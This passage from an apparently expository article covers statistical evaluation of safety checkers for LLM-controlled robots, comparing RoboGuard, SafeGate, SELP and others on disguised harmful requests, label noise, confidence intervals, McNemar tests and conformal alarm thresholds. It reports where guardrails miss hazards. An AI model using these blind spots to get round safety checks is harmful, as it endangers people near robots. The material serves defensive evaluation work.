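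These results are strong for the hazards tested, but the seven behaviours fit the three rules closely. Secret surveillance violates privacy, a forbidden area is a hazardous one, and most of the others involve injuring someone. The test shows that RoboGuard can apply suitable rules to new rooms and new wordings, but it gives much less evidence about hazards for which nobody wrote a suitable rule. The safe behaviours were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A harder test would include harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as driving up to a person to deliver a parcel.

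### The same guardrail in a rival's test

The SafeGate researchers later ran RoboGuard on their own household commands, and it did far worse.

| | Designers' test | SafeGate researchers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 210 disguised requests, from seven behaviours | 100 household commands |
| Unsafe cases stopped | About 97.5% of unsafe plans (calculated) | 61 of 100 |
| Safe cases stopped | None, from ten behaviours | 21 of 83 (25%) |

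In a separate simulation, RoboGuard let through 28 of 30 hazardous scenarios. The scenarios formed three groups of ten. In the first, harmless elements became dangerous in combination. In the second, the robot lacked a critical fact. In the third, the action went smoothly but left a hazard for someone else. RoboGuard apparently stopped none of the scenarios in the second and third groups.

The difference in hazards probably explains much of this. "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks none of RoboGuard's three original rules. The danger comes from missing information about the bottle, but RoboGuard cannot hand the decision to a person, so it could only allow or block the command. It missed hazards most often when no explicit rule covered them, as one would expect from a guardrail that enforces explicit rules.

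The rules may also have been unsuitable. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes the constraints as written in advance but does not list them. Three rules written for a robot that drives around offices may not suit one that serves food and carries hot drinks. Poor rules could cause both missed hazards and false stops, whereas unfamiliar hazards cannot explain the false stops, because those 21 commands were safe.

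The two tests also gave RoboGuard different things to check. Its designers had it compare a plan with a map. The SafeGate researchers gave every system the same command and scene description, before any planning. That makes the inputs equal, but RoboGuard wasn't designed for use at that stage, and its language model isn't supposed to see the user's command.

Finally, a rival team configured the checker. Nothing suggests bad faith, but small differences in setup can affect the results. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning from RoboGuard's language model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made the model's sampling more random, the share reached 25.7%. A team will usually find and fix such problems in its own checker, but it has less reason to look for them in a competitor's.

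*RoboSafe*'s test of ThinkSafe suggests that a competitor's results can still be sound. ThinkSafe blocked most safe tasks in that test, and *SafeAgentBench*, written by the team that created ThinkSafe, also reports that a GPT-4 filter of this kind blocked many safe tasks. Because the designers and a competitor found the same weakness, poor configuration is an unlikely explanation. There is no such agreement about RoboGuard.

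The 61% figure is more relevant to someone choosing a checker for a household robot, because the commands are closer to what the robot would receive. It suggests that RoboGuard does not transfer automatically, but it is weaker evidence of how well RoboGuard could work with good household rules. To separate the explanations, RoboGuard's designers could write rules for the home and a third team could choose the commands.

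### Who decides that a case is unsafe

In all these tests, someone had to provide the correct labels. People can use context that a formal condition leaves out, but they are slow and disagree about borderline cases. The SafeGate benchmark let experts label a case "ambiguous" instead of choosing yes or no, but its paper does not report how often they agreed.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a label applies to a request or to a plan. In the RoboGuard evaluation, the labels applied to requests. When the physical robot was asked to find a person and collide with them, its map was still empty, so the planner began by exploring. RoboGuard allowed this and only added a constraint once a person appeared on the map. An evaluator who gave every plan the label of its request would count RoboGuard's correct approval of the harmless first plan as a miss.

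A language model can label thousands of cases cheaply. SafeAgentBench uses GPT-4 to judge whether a plan would accomplish its task, which for a hazardous task means causing the harm. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with 1,008 human ratings between 90.4% and 91.9% of the time, depending on the type of task. SafeAgentBench also scores the detailed hazardous tasks by checking the final state of the simulator, and the two methods often disagree, even about which agent is most dangerous. By the simulator check, an agent called Lota-Bench carried out 60% of those tasks, more than any of the other eight agents. By GPT-4's verdicts, it carried out 38%, and five other agents carried out more. The methods measure somewhat different things, since a sound plan can fail because of a faulty physics engine.

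Raw agreement of about 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. If two labellers each call 90% of cases safe, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 91% observed agreement, kappa is 0.82 if both labellers mark half the cases unsafe, but only 0.50 if they both mark a tenth unsafe. SafeAgentBench's agreement figures could therefore reflect either good or mediocre labelling.

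A high kappa shows only that the labellers agree with each other. Two people with the same training, or two language models with similar training data, can agree perfectly and overlook the same hazard. Kappa also doesn't show whether labellers more often mark safe cases as unsafe or unsafe cases as safe, and these two errors affect a measured detection rate very differently.

### What wrong labels do to a perfect checker

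Suppose a checker makes no errors, but the labels are wrong for 5% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones. The test contains 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly unsafe. The labeller correctly marks 95 of those as unsafe, but also wrongly marks 45 of the 900 safe cases as unsafe. The evaluator therefore counts 140 unsafe cases. The checker stops 95 of them, so its measured detection rate is 68%.

| | 100 unsafe, 900 safe | 500 unsafe, 500 safe |
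|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases labelled unsafe | 95 | 475 |
| Safe cases labelled unsafe | 45 | 25 |
| Measured detection rate | 95 / 140 = 68% | 475 / 500 = 95% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 5 / 860 = 0.6% | 25 / 500 = 5% |

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the same checker and labeller give a detection rate of 95%. As unsafe cases become rarer, safe cases wrongly labelled unsafe make up a larger share of all the cases labelled unsafe, and the measured rate falls. With only 20 unsafe cases in 1,000, it would be 28%. If the labels were wrong 9% of the time, which is roughly how often GPT-4 and people disagreed in SafeAgentBench, a perfect checker would have a measured detection rate of 53% on the set with 100 unsafe cases.

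Label errors can also make a checker look better than it is. If the labeller gets 5% of both the safe and unsafe cases wrong, a checker that makes exactly the same mistakes has a measured detection rate of 100% and a measured false-positive rate of zero. It would easily outscore a perfect checker, even though it misses 5% of the unsafe cases and stops 5% of the safe ones. This could happen, at least in part, when the same language model labels the test cases and powers the checker.

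People should review every case in which the checker and the label disagree, plus a random sample of the cases in which they agree. With the perfect checker, reviewing the disagreements would take 50 of the 1,000 cases and correct every wrong label. The checker that shares the labeller's mistakes would never disagree with the labels, so only the random sample could reveal the errors.

### Correcting rates judged by a model

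When a model has labelled far more cases than people can review, statistics can remove some of the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978. People label a small set of cases, and the evaluator uses it to estimate two properties of the judging model. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe cases that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe cases that it labels safe. (Lee and colleagues write about correct and incorrect answers, but the arithmetic is the same.) The share of cases that the model labels unsafe is then

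labelled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

To get a detection rate, an evaluator can apply this formula separately to the cases the checker stopped and the cases it passed. In the example with 100 unsafe cases, the judge labels 95 of the 100 stopped cases unsafe, which the formula corrects to (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 100%. The judge also labels 45 of the 900 passed cases unsafe, or 5%, which the formula corrects to zero. All 100 unsafe cases are therefore among the stopped cases, which gives the correct detection rate of 100%.

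The result is only as certain as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people had labelled 100 truly safe cases to estimate the specificity. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, without their small-sample adjustments, then gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 45 for the number of unsafe cases among the 900 passed ones. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 100 / 145, or 69%, hardly better than the uncorrected figure. With 1,000 human-labelled safe cases, the lower bound on the detection rate rises to about 84%. Both calculations treat the number of unsafe cases among the stopped ones as known.

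Human labels on safe cases matter most here, because nearly all of the 900 passed cases are safe. In Lee and colleagues' procedure for dividing the work, people first label about ten safe and ten unsafe cases. The evaluator then uses the judge's apparent error rates to decide how many more of each to collect.

Other estimators can need fewer human labels for the same precision. Prediction-powered inference starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the model's verdicts on the much larger set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared such methods on chatbot answers, using 1,000 random splits of the data. The classical correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost useless, while prediction-powered inference gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44. Lee and colleagues object that these alternatives can be biased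 if the human-labelled cases differ from the test cases, whereas the classical correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates remain the same.

That condition may well fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology exam questions, two judging models scored 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 on another's. Using a single estimate of the judge's error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each system, and the difference between them, before relying on any corrected comparison.

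The same problem can arise within the test of one robot checker. The cases a checker passes probably include more of the subtle ones, which may also be harder for the judge. Suppose that, in the example, the judge wrongly labels 7% of the passed cases unsafe, while the evaluator assumes 5%. The corrected count then includes 20 missed hazards that do not exist, and the perfect checker's measured detection rate falls to 83%. The evaluator should therefore include both stopped and passed cases in the human-labelled sample and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group.

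## How much a small test set can show

Even with perfect labels, a test on a few dozen or a few hundred cases gives only an estimate of the true rate. SafeGate stopped all 100 unsafe commands in its benchmark, but a checker that misses 2% of such commands would still stop all 100 about 13% of the time (0.98^100). A perfect score therefore does not show that the miss rate is zero. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times and the interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

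A confidence interval assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Experts wrote SafeGate's commands rather than drawing them at random from what people ask robots to do. The interval doesn't account for bias in the choice of test cases or for wrong labels, so the real uncertainty is at least as large as the interval indicates.

### The usual interval and where it fails

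Suppose a checker has a true error rate p, and each test case scores 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The scores have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Over n independent cases, the variance of the observed error rate is p(1 − p) / n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With many cases, the observed rate approximately follows a normal distribution, so about 95% of tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate because the true rate is unknown. SafeGate wrongly stopped 6 of 83 safe commands, or 7.2%. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from 1.7% to 12.8%. The standard error is inversely proportional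 to the square root of the number of cases, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

The formula fails when there are no errors. For 0 misses in 100, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 100) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the miss rate is certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this problem in small tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They also simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions on models with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

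That figure averages over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100%. A useful checker has a miss rate close to zero, where the interval does much worse. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated exactly how often the interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. With 591 cases, it does so 94.5% of the time, but with 592 cases, only 79.2%. Error counts are whole numbers, so one extra case can make the interval for a particular count fall just short of the true rate. A large test therefore doesn't guarantee that the usual interval is reliable when errors are rare.

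### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes the collapse by changing one step. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for x errors in n cases, with z = 1.96, gives

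centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For SafeGate's 6 false stops in 83, the interval is centred on 9.1% with a half-width of 5.8 points, so it runs from 3.4% to 14.9%. When there are no errors in n cases, the interval runs from zero to z² / (n + z²), an upper limit of 3.7% for 100 cases.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. If a test produces x errors, the upper limit is the true error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. For 6 errors in 83, the interval runs from 2.7% to 15.1%, slightly wider than Wilson's.

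A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but usually more often, so it is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative and would use it only when that guarantee is required. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for 40 cases or fewer, and find that several alternatives perform about equally well for larger tests. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson's interval to Clopper-Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives formulas for the extra width and for the number of extra cases needed to offset it.

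For a claim about missed hazards, there is good reason to insist on a limit that is guaranteed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Someone deciding whether a checker is safe enough mostly cares how high the miss rate could be, so it makes sense to put the whole 5% risk of error on that side, which gives a one-sided limit. For 0 misses in 100 cases, the one-sided Wilson limit is 2.6%. But a checker with a true miss rate of 2.7% would have no misses in 100 cases 6.5% of the time, more than the 5% the limit is supposed to allow. The exact one-sided limit, 3.0%, is therefore better for a claim that misses are rare, though Wilson is a sensible choice for describing a false-positive rate.

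The table shows these two methods applied to published counts. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a physical robot with 35 disguised harmful requests and ten safe tasks. The other rows come from the SafeGate benchmark.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% limit or interval |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, unsafe commands missed: 0 of 100 | 0% | up to 3.0% (exact, one-sided) |
| RoboGuard, harmful plans carried out: 0 of 35 | 0% | up to 8.2% (exact, one-sided) |
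| RoboGuard, safe tasks stopped: 0 of 10 | 0% | up to 26% (exact, one-sided) |
| SafeGate, safe commands stopped: 6 of 83 | 7.2% | 3.4% to 14.9% (Wilson) |
| SELP, safe commands stopped: 12 of 83 | 14.5% | 8.5% to 23.6% (Wilson) |
| RoboGuard, safe commands stopped: 21 of 83 | 25.3% | 17.2% to 35.6% (Wilson) |

RoboGuard wrongly stopped none of the ten safe tasks in its designers' test, but 25% of those in a rival team's test. The designers' test was too small to rule out the rival team's figure, because a checker that wrongly stops 25% of safe tasks still has about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. The two teams also tested different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

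The Bayesian interval depends on a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each true rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible, which gives an upper limit of 28.5% for 0 errors in 10 cases. Brown and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and their limit for the same result is 21.7%. Both priors are reasonable, and the choice between them moves the limit by about seven points with ten cases but hardly matters with hundreds.

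Bayesian methods are more useful for combined scores such as F1. None of the formulas above apply to F1 because it is not a simple average over cases. Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of plausible sets of rates for the four cells of the outcome table, calculate F1 for each set, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the F1 values.

### The rule of three

The exact limit for a test without errors is easy to derive. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

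(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications with new keyhole techniques, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. With 10 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

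Rearranging the equation gives the number of unsafe cases a checker must stop, without a miss, to demonstrate a given detection rate with 95% confidence. If the evaluator decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs over 50% more cases.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

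SafeGate, GPT-4o and Gemini each stopped all 100 unsafe commands in SafeGate's test. This is enough to demonstrate 95% detection on commands of that kind, but 100 commands are far too few to demonstrate 99%. The test also cannot rank the three by detection rate, since one could miss 2% of such commands and another 0.1%. Even a checker that stopped all 450 hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench would demonstrate no more than 99.3% detection.

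A good checker can easily fail such a test. A checker with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss (0.99^59), even though the test is meant to demonstrate a rate of only 95%. A checker with a true rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance of passing the 299-case test. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a checker far better than the target or a longer test that tolerates some misses.

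Averaging the limits for separate categories also gives an overall limit that is too pessimistic. Suppose a checker stops all of 25 unsafe cases in each of four hazard categories. The upper limit on the miss rate is 11.3% for each category, so averaging the four gives 11.3% for the overall miss rate, assuming the categories are equally common. But the limit calculated from all 100 cases is 3.0%. The four true rates are unlikely to all lie near their upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding and proposes a different formula for comparing risks. An evaluator who needs an overall rate should calculate it from the pooled cases, and report the separate limits to show how uncertain the rate for each category is.

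### Cases that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. In the simulated test of RoboGuard, the 210 runs for each style of prompt came from only seven harmful behaviours, with 30 runs of each. If RoboGuard's language model does not classify a hammer as a possible weapon, it will probably fail to detect the danger in many rephrasings of the same request.

Let r be the correlation between the results of two cases from the same source, such as the same behaviour. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the results are always identical. The sum of m results from one source, each with variance v, has variance

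m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v

where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of correlated results. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the cases were independent, the variance would be v / m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when a sample includes several people from the same household or village. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same information.

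In the RoboGuard test, m is 30. If we assume r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 210 runs give about as much information as 31 independent cases. This result depends heavily on the assumed value of r.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent cases that 210 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 210 |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 31 |
| 0.74 | 22.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 30 | 7 |

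The values 0.04 and 0.74 come from tests of language models. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of one mathematics problem that differed in details such as names and numbers, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. Rephrasings of one harmful request seem closer to the mathematics variants. But Ravichandran and colleagues randomised the maps by adding and removing objects and regions, which should lower the correlation. Even so, they observed that failures arose from complex requirements or subtle meanings, which suggests that some behaviours were harder than others and that r is above zero.

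With disguised requests, the robot carried out harmful plans in 2.3% of the 210 runs, or about five. If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 1.0% to 5.3%. If they carried only as much information as 31 independent cases, it would widen to about 0.3% to 15%. The reported result is 2.3% ± 1.5%, where the 1.5% is a standard deviation, not a confidence interval. If all five failures came from the weapon search, the failure rate for that behaviour would be about 17%.

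The 35 requests on the physical robot also came from the seven behaviours, with five rephrasings of each. At r = 0.2 they are equivalent to about 19 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 8.2% to about 14%. If rephrasings of a behaviour always had the same result, there would be only seven independent cases, and the limit would be 35%.

More rephrasings would hardly help. Doubling them in the simulated test would give 420 runs, equivalent to about 33 independent cases at r = 0.2, compared with 31 before. Doubling the number of behaviours instead would also give 420 runs, but these would be equivalent to about 62 independent cases. With seven behaviours and this correlation, the equivalent number of independent cases cannot exceed 7 / 0.2 = 35, however many rephrasings are used.

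In Qiu's measurements, the score on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of the test set when each problem came from a different template. When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, the score varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the true score only about half the time.

This is difficult to correct from the test results alone. A common remedy is to resample whole sources at random and see how much the score changes. With ten templates, the resulting 95% interval contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the programming tasks came from a single project, the interval never contained the true score, because there was only one source to resample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a standard correction for clustered questions also gave intervals that were too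 narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the clusters worked well at every test size.

Qiu instead estimates r from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot test with at least 15 sources, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For simple accuracy scores, this brought the intervals' coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The method is less certain for robots because, as Qiu stresses, r is specific to each combination of model and benchmark, and the measured values come from mathematics and programming. Evaluators of robot checkers could publish each run's result and source so that later teams can estimate r for robot hazards.

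The correction also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a robot could receive requests for only these seven behaviours, the test would cover them all, and the choice of behaviours would add no uncertainty. The design effect matters when the seven represent a wider range of harmful requests, as people usually assume when they read a guardrail's success rate.

### Repeated runs and new cases

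Running the same case again is the extreme form of dependence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a checker built on one can pass a command today and stop it tomorrow. Repeating each case shows how much of this variation there is, but it reveals nothing about other hazards. For k runs on each of n cases, the variance of the average error rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between cases) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × k)

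Running each case more times reduces only the variation between runs of the same case. Suppose there is time for 300 checks, and two runs on the same case have a correlation of 0.5. Running 30 cases ten times each gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 checks provide about as much information as 55 independent cases, compared with 300 if each check used a different case. If the checker always gives the same verdict for the same input, ten runs provide no more information than one.

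Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how reliably a checker stops the same command, which matters because a person may repeat a dangerous command after a refusal. If a checker stops the command nine times in ten and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it lets the command through at least once is 27% in three attempts and 52% in seven (1 − 0.9^7). In the *Inspect Robots* test, one model refused a particular instruction once in 20 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 23.6% for the refusal rate. This interval applies to that model and that instruction. The test had only four unsafe instructions, so it provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a fifth.

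An evaluation should report the number of distinct cases and the number of runs per case separately, because "1,000 trials" could mean 1,000 hazards tested once each or ten hazards tested 100 times each.

### Comparing two checkers on the same cases

SafeGate wrongly stopped 6 of the 83 safe commands and SELP wrongly stopped 12. Because both checkers judged the same commands, only those on which they disagreed help show whether their false-positive rates differ. Checking whether their Wilson intervals overlap, as they do here, is therefore a poor way to compare them.

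McNemar's test uses just those. Let b be the number of safe commands that only SELP stopped and c the number that only SafeGate stopped. If the two checkers have the same false-positive rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

chi-square = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A large chi-square value means the lopsided disagreements are unlikely to be due to chance alone. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* reports a chi-square of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.109 for this comparison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checkers were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

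The paper does not report b and c, but the reader can infer them. SELP stopped six more commands than SafeGate, so b − c = 6. Since 36 / (b + c) ≈ 2.6, b + c is about 14, which makes b 10 and c 4.

| | SELP stopped it | SELP passed it |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate stopped it | 2 | 4 |
| SafeGate passed it | 10 | 67 |

These counts give the reported chi-square of 2.57 and p-value of 0.109. The same calculation also gives whole numbers for the other published comparisons (35 disagreements against 1 for GPT-4o, 67 against 0 for Gemini and 20 against 5 for RoboGuard), so the inference is fairly safe.

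The chi-square formula relies on another normal approximation, which is not very reliable with only 14 disagreements. The exact version calculates the probability that 14 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction, which is 0.18. Neither calculation shows that SafeGate stops fewer safe commands than SELP.

The test also has not shown that the two checkers are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the difference, based on the disagreements and the normal approximation, runs from SafeGate being 1.5 percentage points worse to 15.9 points better. With twice as many commands and disagreements in the same proportion, 20 against 8, the exact p-value would be 0.036.

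The number of disagreements matters as much as the gap between the two rates. If SafeGate had stopped six commands and SELP had stopped the same six plus six others, the rates would be unchanged, but the disagreements would be 6 against 0 and the exact p-value 0.03. Readers cannot work out the number of disagreements from the two false-positive rates alone, so papers that compare checkers should publish b and c.

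SELP missed 26 unsafe commands and SafeGate missed none. All 26 disagreements favour SafeGate, and the exact p-value is far below one in a million. With GPT-4o and Gemini, there were no disagreements on unsafe commands, so the test has no data to use.

### Many comparisons

At a 5% significance threshold, an average of one in 20 comparisons between equally good checkers will produce a false finding. With four independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. With 20, it is about 64%.

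The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The SafeGate paper reports four comparisons on safe commands, so the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. SafeGate's advantages over GPT-4o, Gemini and RoboGuard remain significant at that threshold. The RoboGuard comparison has the largest p-value of the three, reported as 0.003, or 0.004 by the exact test. The correction is valid even when the comparisons share the same test cases, as they do here, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

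Unreported comparisons are a bigger problem. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a checker, each of which detects exactly 95% of unsafe cases, and tests each on a separate set of 59. Any one version has a 4.8% chance of scoring 100%, so the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. If the team publishes only that version, its perfect score appears to show that it detects more than 95% of unsafe cases, although none of the versions does. Testing the chosen version once more on new cases solves the problem, as long as the team reports that result whatever it is.

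### Stopping a test early

Robot trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators are tempted to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. With ordinary statistics, this raises the risk of a false finding. An evaluator who keeps testing until a checker has stopped 59 unsafe cases in a row will eventually succeed with almost any checker. A checker that misses 5% of unsafe cases will reach that streak after about 390 cases on average. The requirement of 59 error-free cases is valid only if the evaluator fixes the length of the test in advance.

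Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the total risk of a false finding below the chosen limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test called STEP for comparing two robot policies. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and can stop sooner if one policy is clearly better. The evaluator can also add trials after an inconclusive result and analyse all the data again without inflating the error rate. In numerical experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

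Two later methods extend the idea. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) handles measures more detailed than success or failure, which can further reduce the number of trials. For a checker, such a measure might be how close the robot came to a person before it stopped. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies at once and assigns more trials to those that are hard to tell apart. The evaluator can stop at any point and get at least a partial ranking, with a bounded probability of error. The method can also use simulator results to decide which hardware trials to run first. If the simulator is misleading, the evaluator may need more trials, but the bound still holds.

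These methods compare policies by how well they perform tasks, so someone would have to adapt them to checkers. For two checkers that judge the same cases, a sequential version of McNemar's test could count disagreements as they arrive. Running fewer trials would matter most where every unsafe case requires a physical robot. A checker that reads written commands or recorded motions can judge thousands of cases overnight, so the test is usually limited by how many distinct hazards people have collected and labelled.

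## How the alarm threshold is set and what it guarantees

Many checkers, including *SAFE*, produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Changing the threshold changes both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, even if the model that produces the score stays the same. A published detection rate therefore applies to the checker at a particular threshold.

### What moving the threshold does

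Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present VLA-TuG, a small neural network that takes a VLA's internal state and outputs a failure score. They measure the early detection rate, which counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure itself. On new runs of tasks that VLA-TuG had trained on, a low threshold caught 92% of failures in time but also stopped 46% of successful runs. A higher threshold caught 73% of failures and stopped 19% of successful runs. The strictest of seven settings caught 53% of failures and stopped 9% of successful runs.

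Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. Researchers often report the area under this curve because they can compute it without choosing a threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% means guessing. *SAFE* computes the area from the highest score in each run because a single threshold crossing triggers an alarm. The better of its two versions averaged 78% on unseen tasks in simulation.

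Checkers with the same area under the ROC curve can differ greatly. Suppose checker A scores 60% of unsafe cases above every safe case but cannot distinguish the other 40% from safe cases. Checker B scores every unsafe case above 60% of safe cases but cannot distinguish unsafe cases from the other 40% of safe ones. Both have an area of 80%.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
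|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

B would be better for someone who could tolerate stopping 40% of harmless actions. Hardly anyone could, so what matters is the left end of the curve, where false positives are rare. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), PrefixGuard, an earlier system for software agents, showed that a score can rank runs well and still give no useful first alarm at a low false-alarm rate.

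The ordinary area under the curve also doesn't reflect when the alarm comes. To address both problems, Podolinsky and colleagues plot the early detection rate against the false-positive rate, measure the area only up to a false-positive rate of 40%, and report it as a share of the largest possible area. A checker that stopped runs at random would score at most 20%, even if all its alarms came early. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG scored between 26% and 48%, depending on the robot and benchmark, and their version of SAFE with a recurrent network scored between 25% and 51%. The lowest scores came from a physical robot arm, where both checkers were only slightly better than chance.

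### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the scores of recorded runs so that the false-positive rate stays at or below a chosen target on average. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest version uses only the highest score from each run.

Suppose a team has 50 successful runs and wants a false-positive rate of at most 10%. It sorts the 50 highest scores, which divide the scale into 51 gaps, counting the two open ends. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. The team sets the threshold at the 46th lowest score, which leaves five gaps above it. The chance of a false alarm is then 5/51, or 9.8%. In general, for n successful runs and a target α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

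k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, no recorded score is high enough and the threshold becomes infinite, so the checker never raises an alarm. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine successful runs, and a 1% target at least 99.

*SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold varies over time. One reason to do so is that one of its two networks adds up its outputs step by step, so the score rises during every run, including successful ones. A constant threshold low enough to catch an early failure could stop a long successful run near its end. The calibration works as follows:

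1. The researchers collect successful runs and record the score at every step.
2. They average the scores at each step, which gives the typical path of a successful run, and measure how widely the scores spread around it.
3. For each run, they find the largest amount by which its score rose above the typical path, relative to the spread at that step.
4. They choose a level that about 1 − α of the successful runs stay below throughout, using the same ranking argument as before.
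5. The typical path plus this margin is the upper edge of a band. During operation, the checker raises an alarm the first time the score leaves the band.

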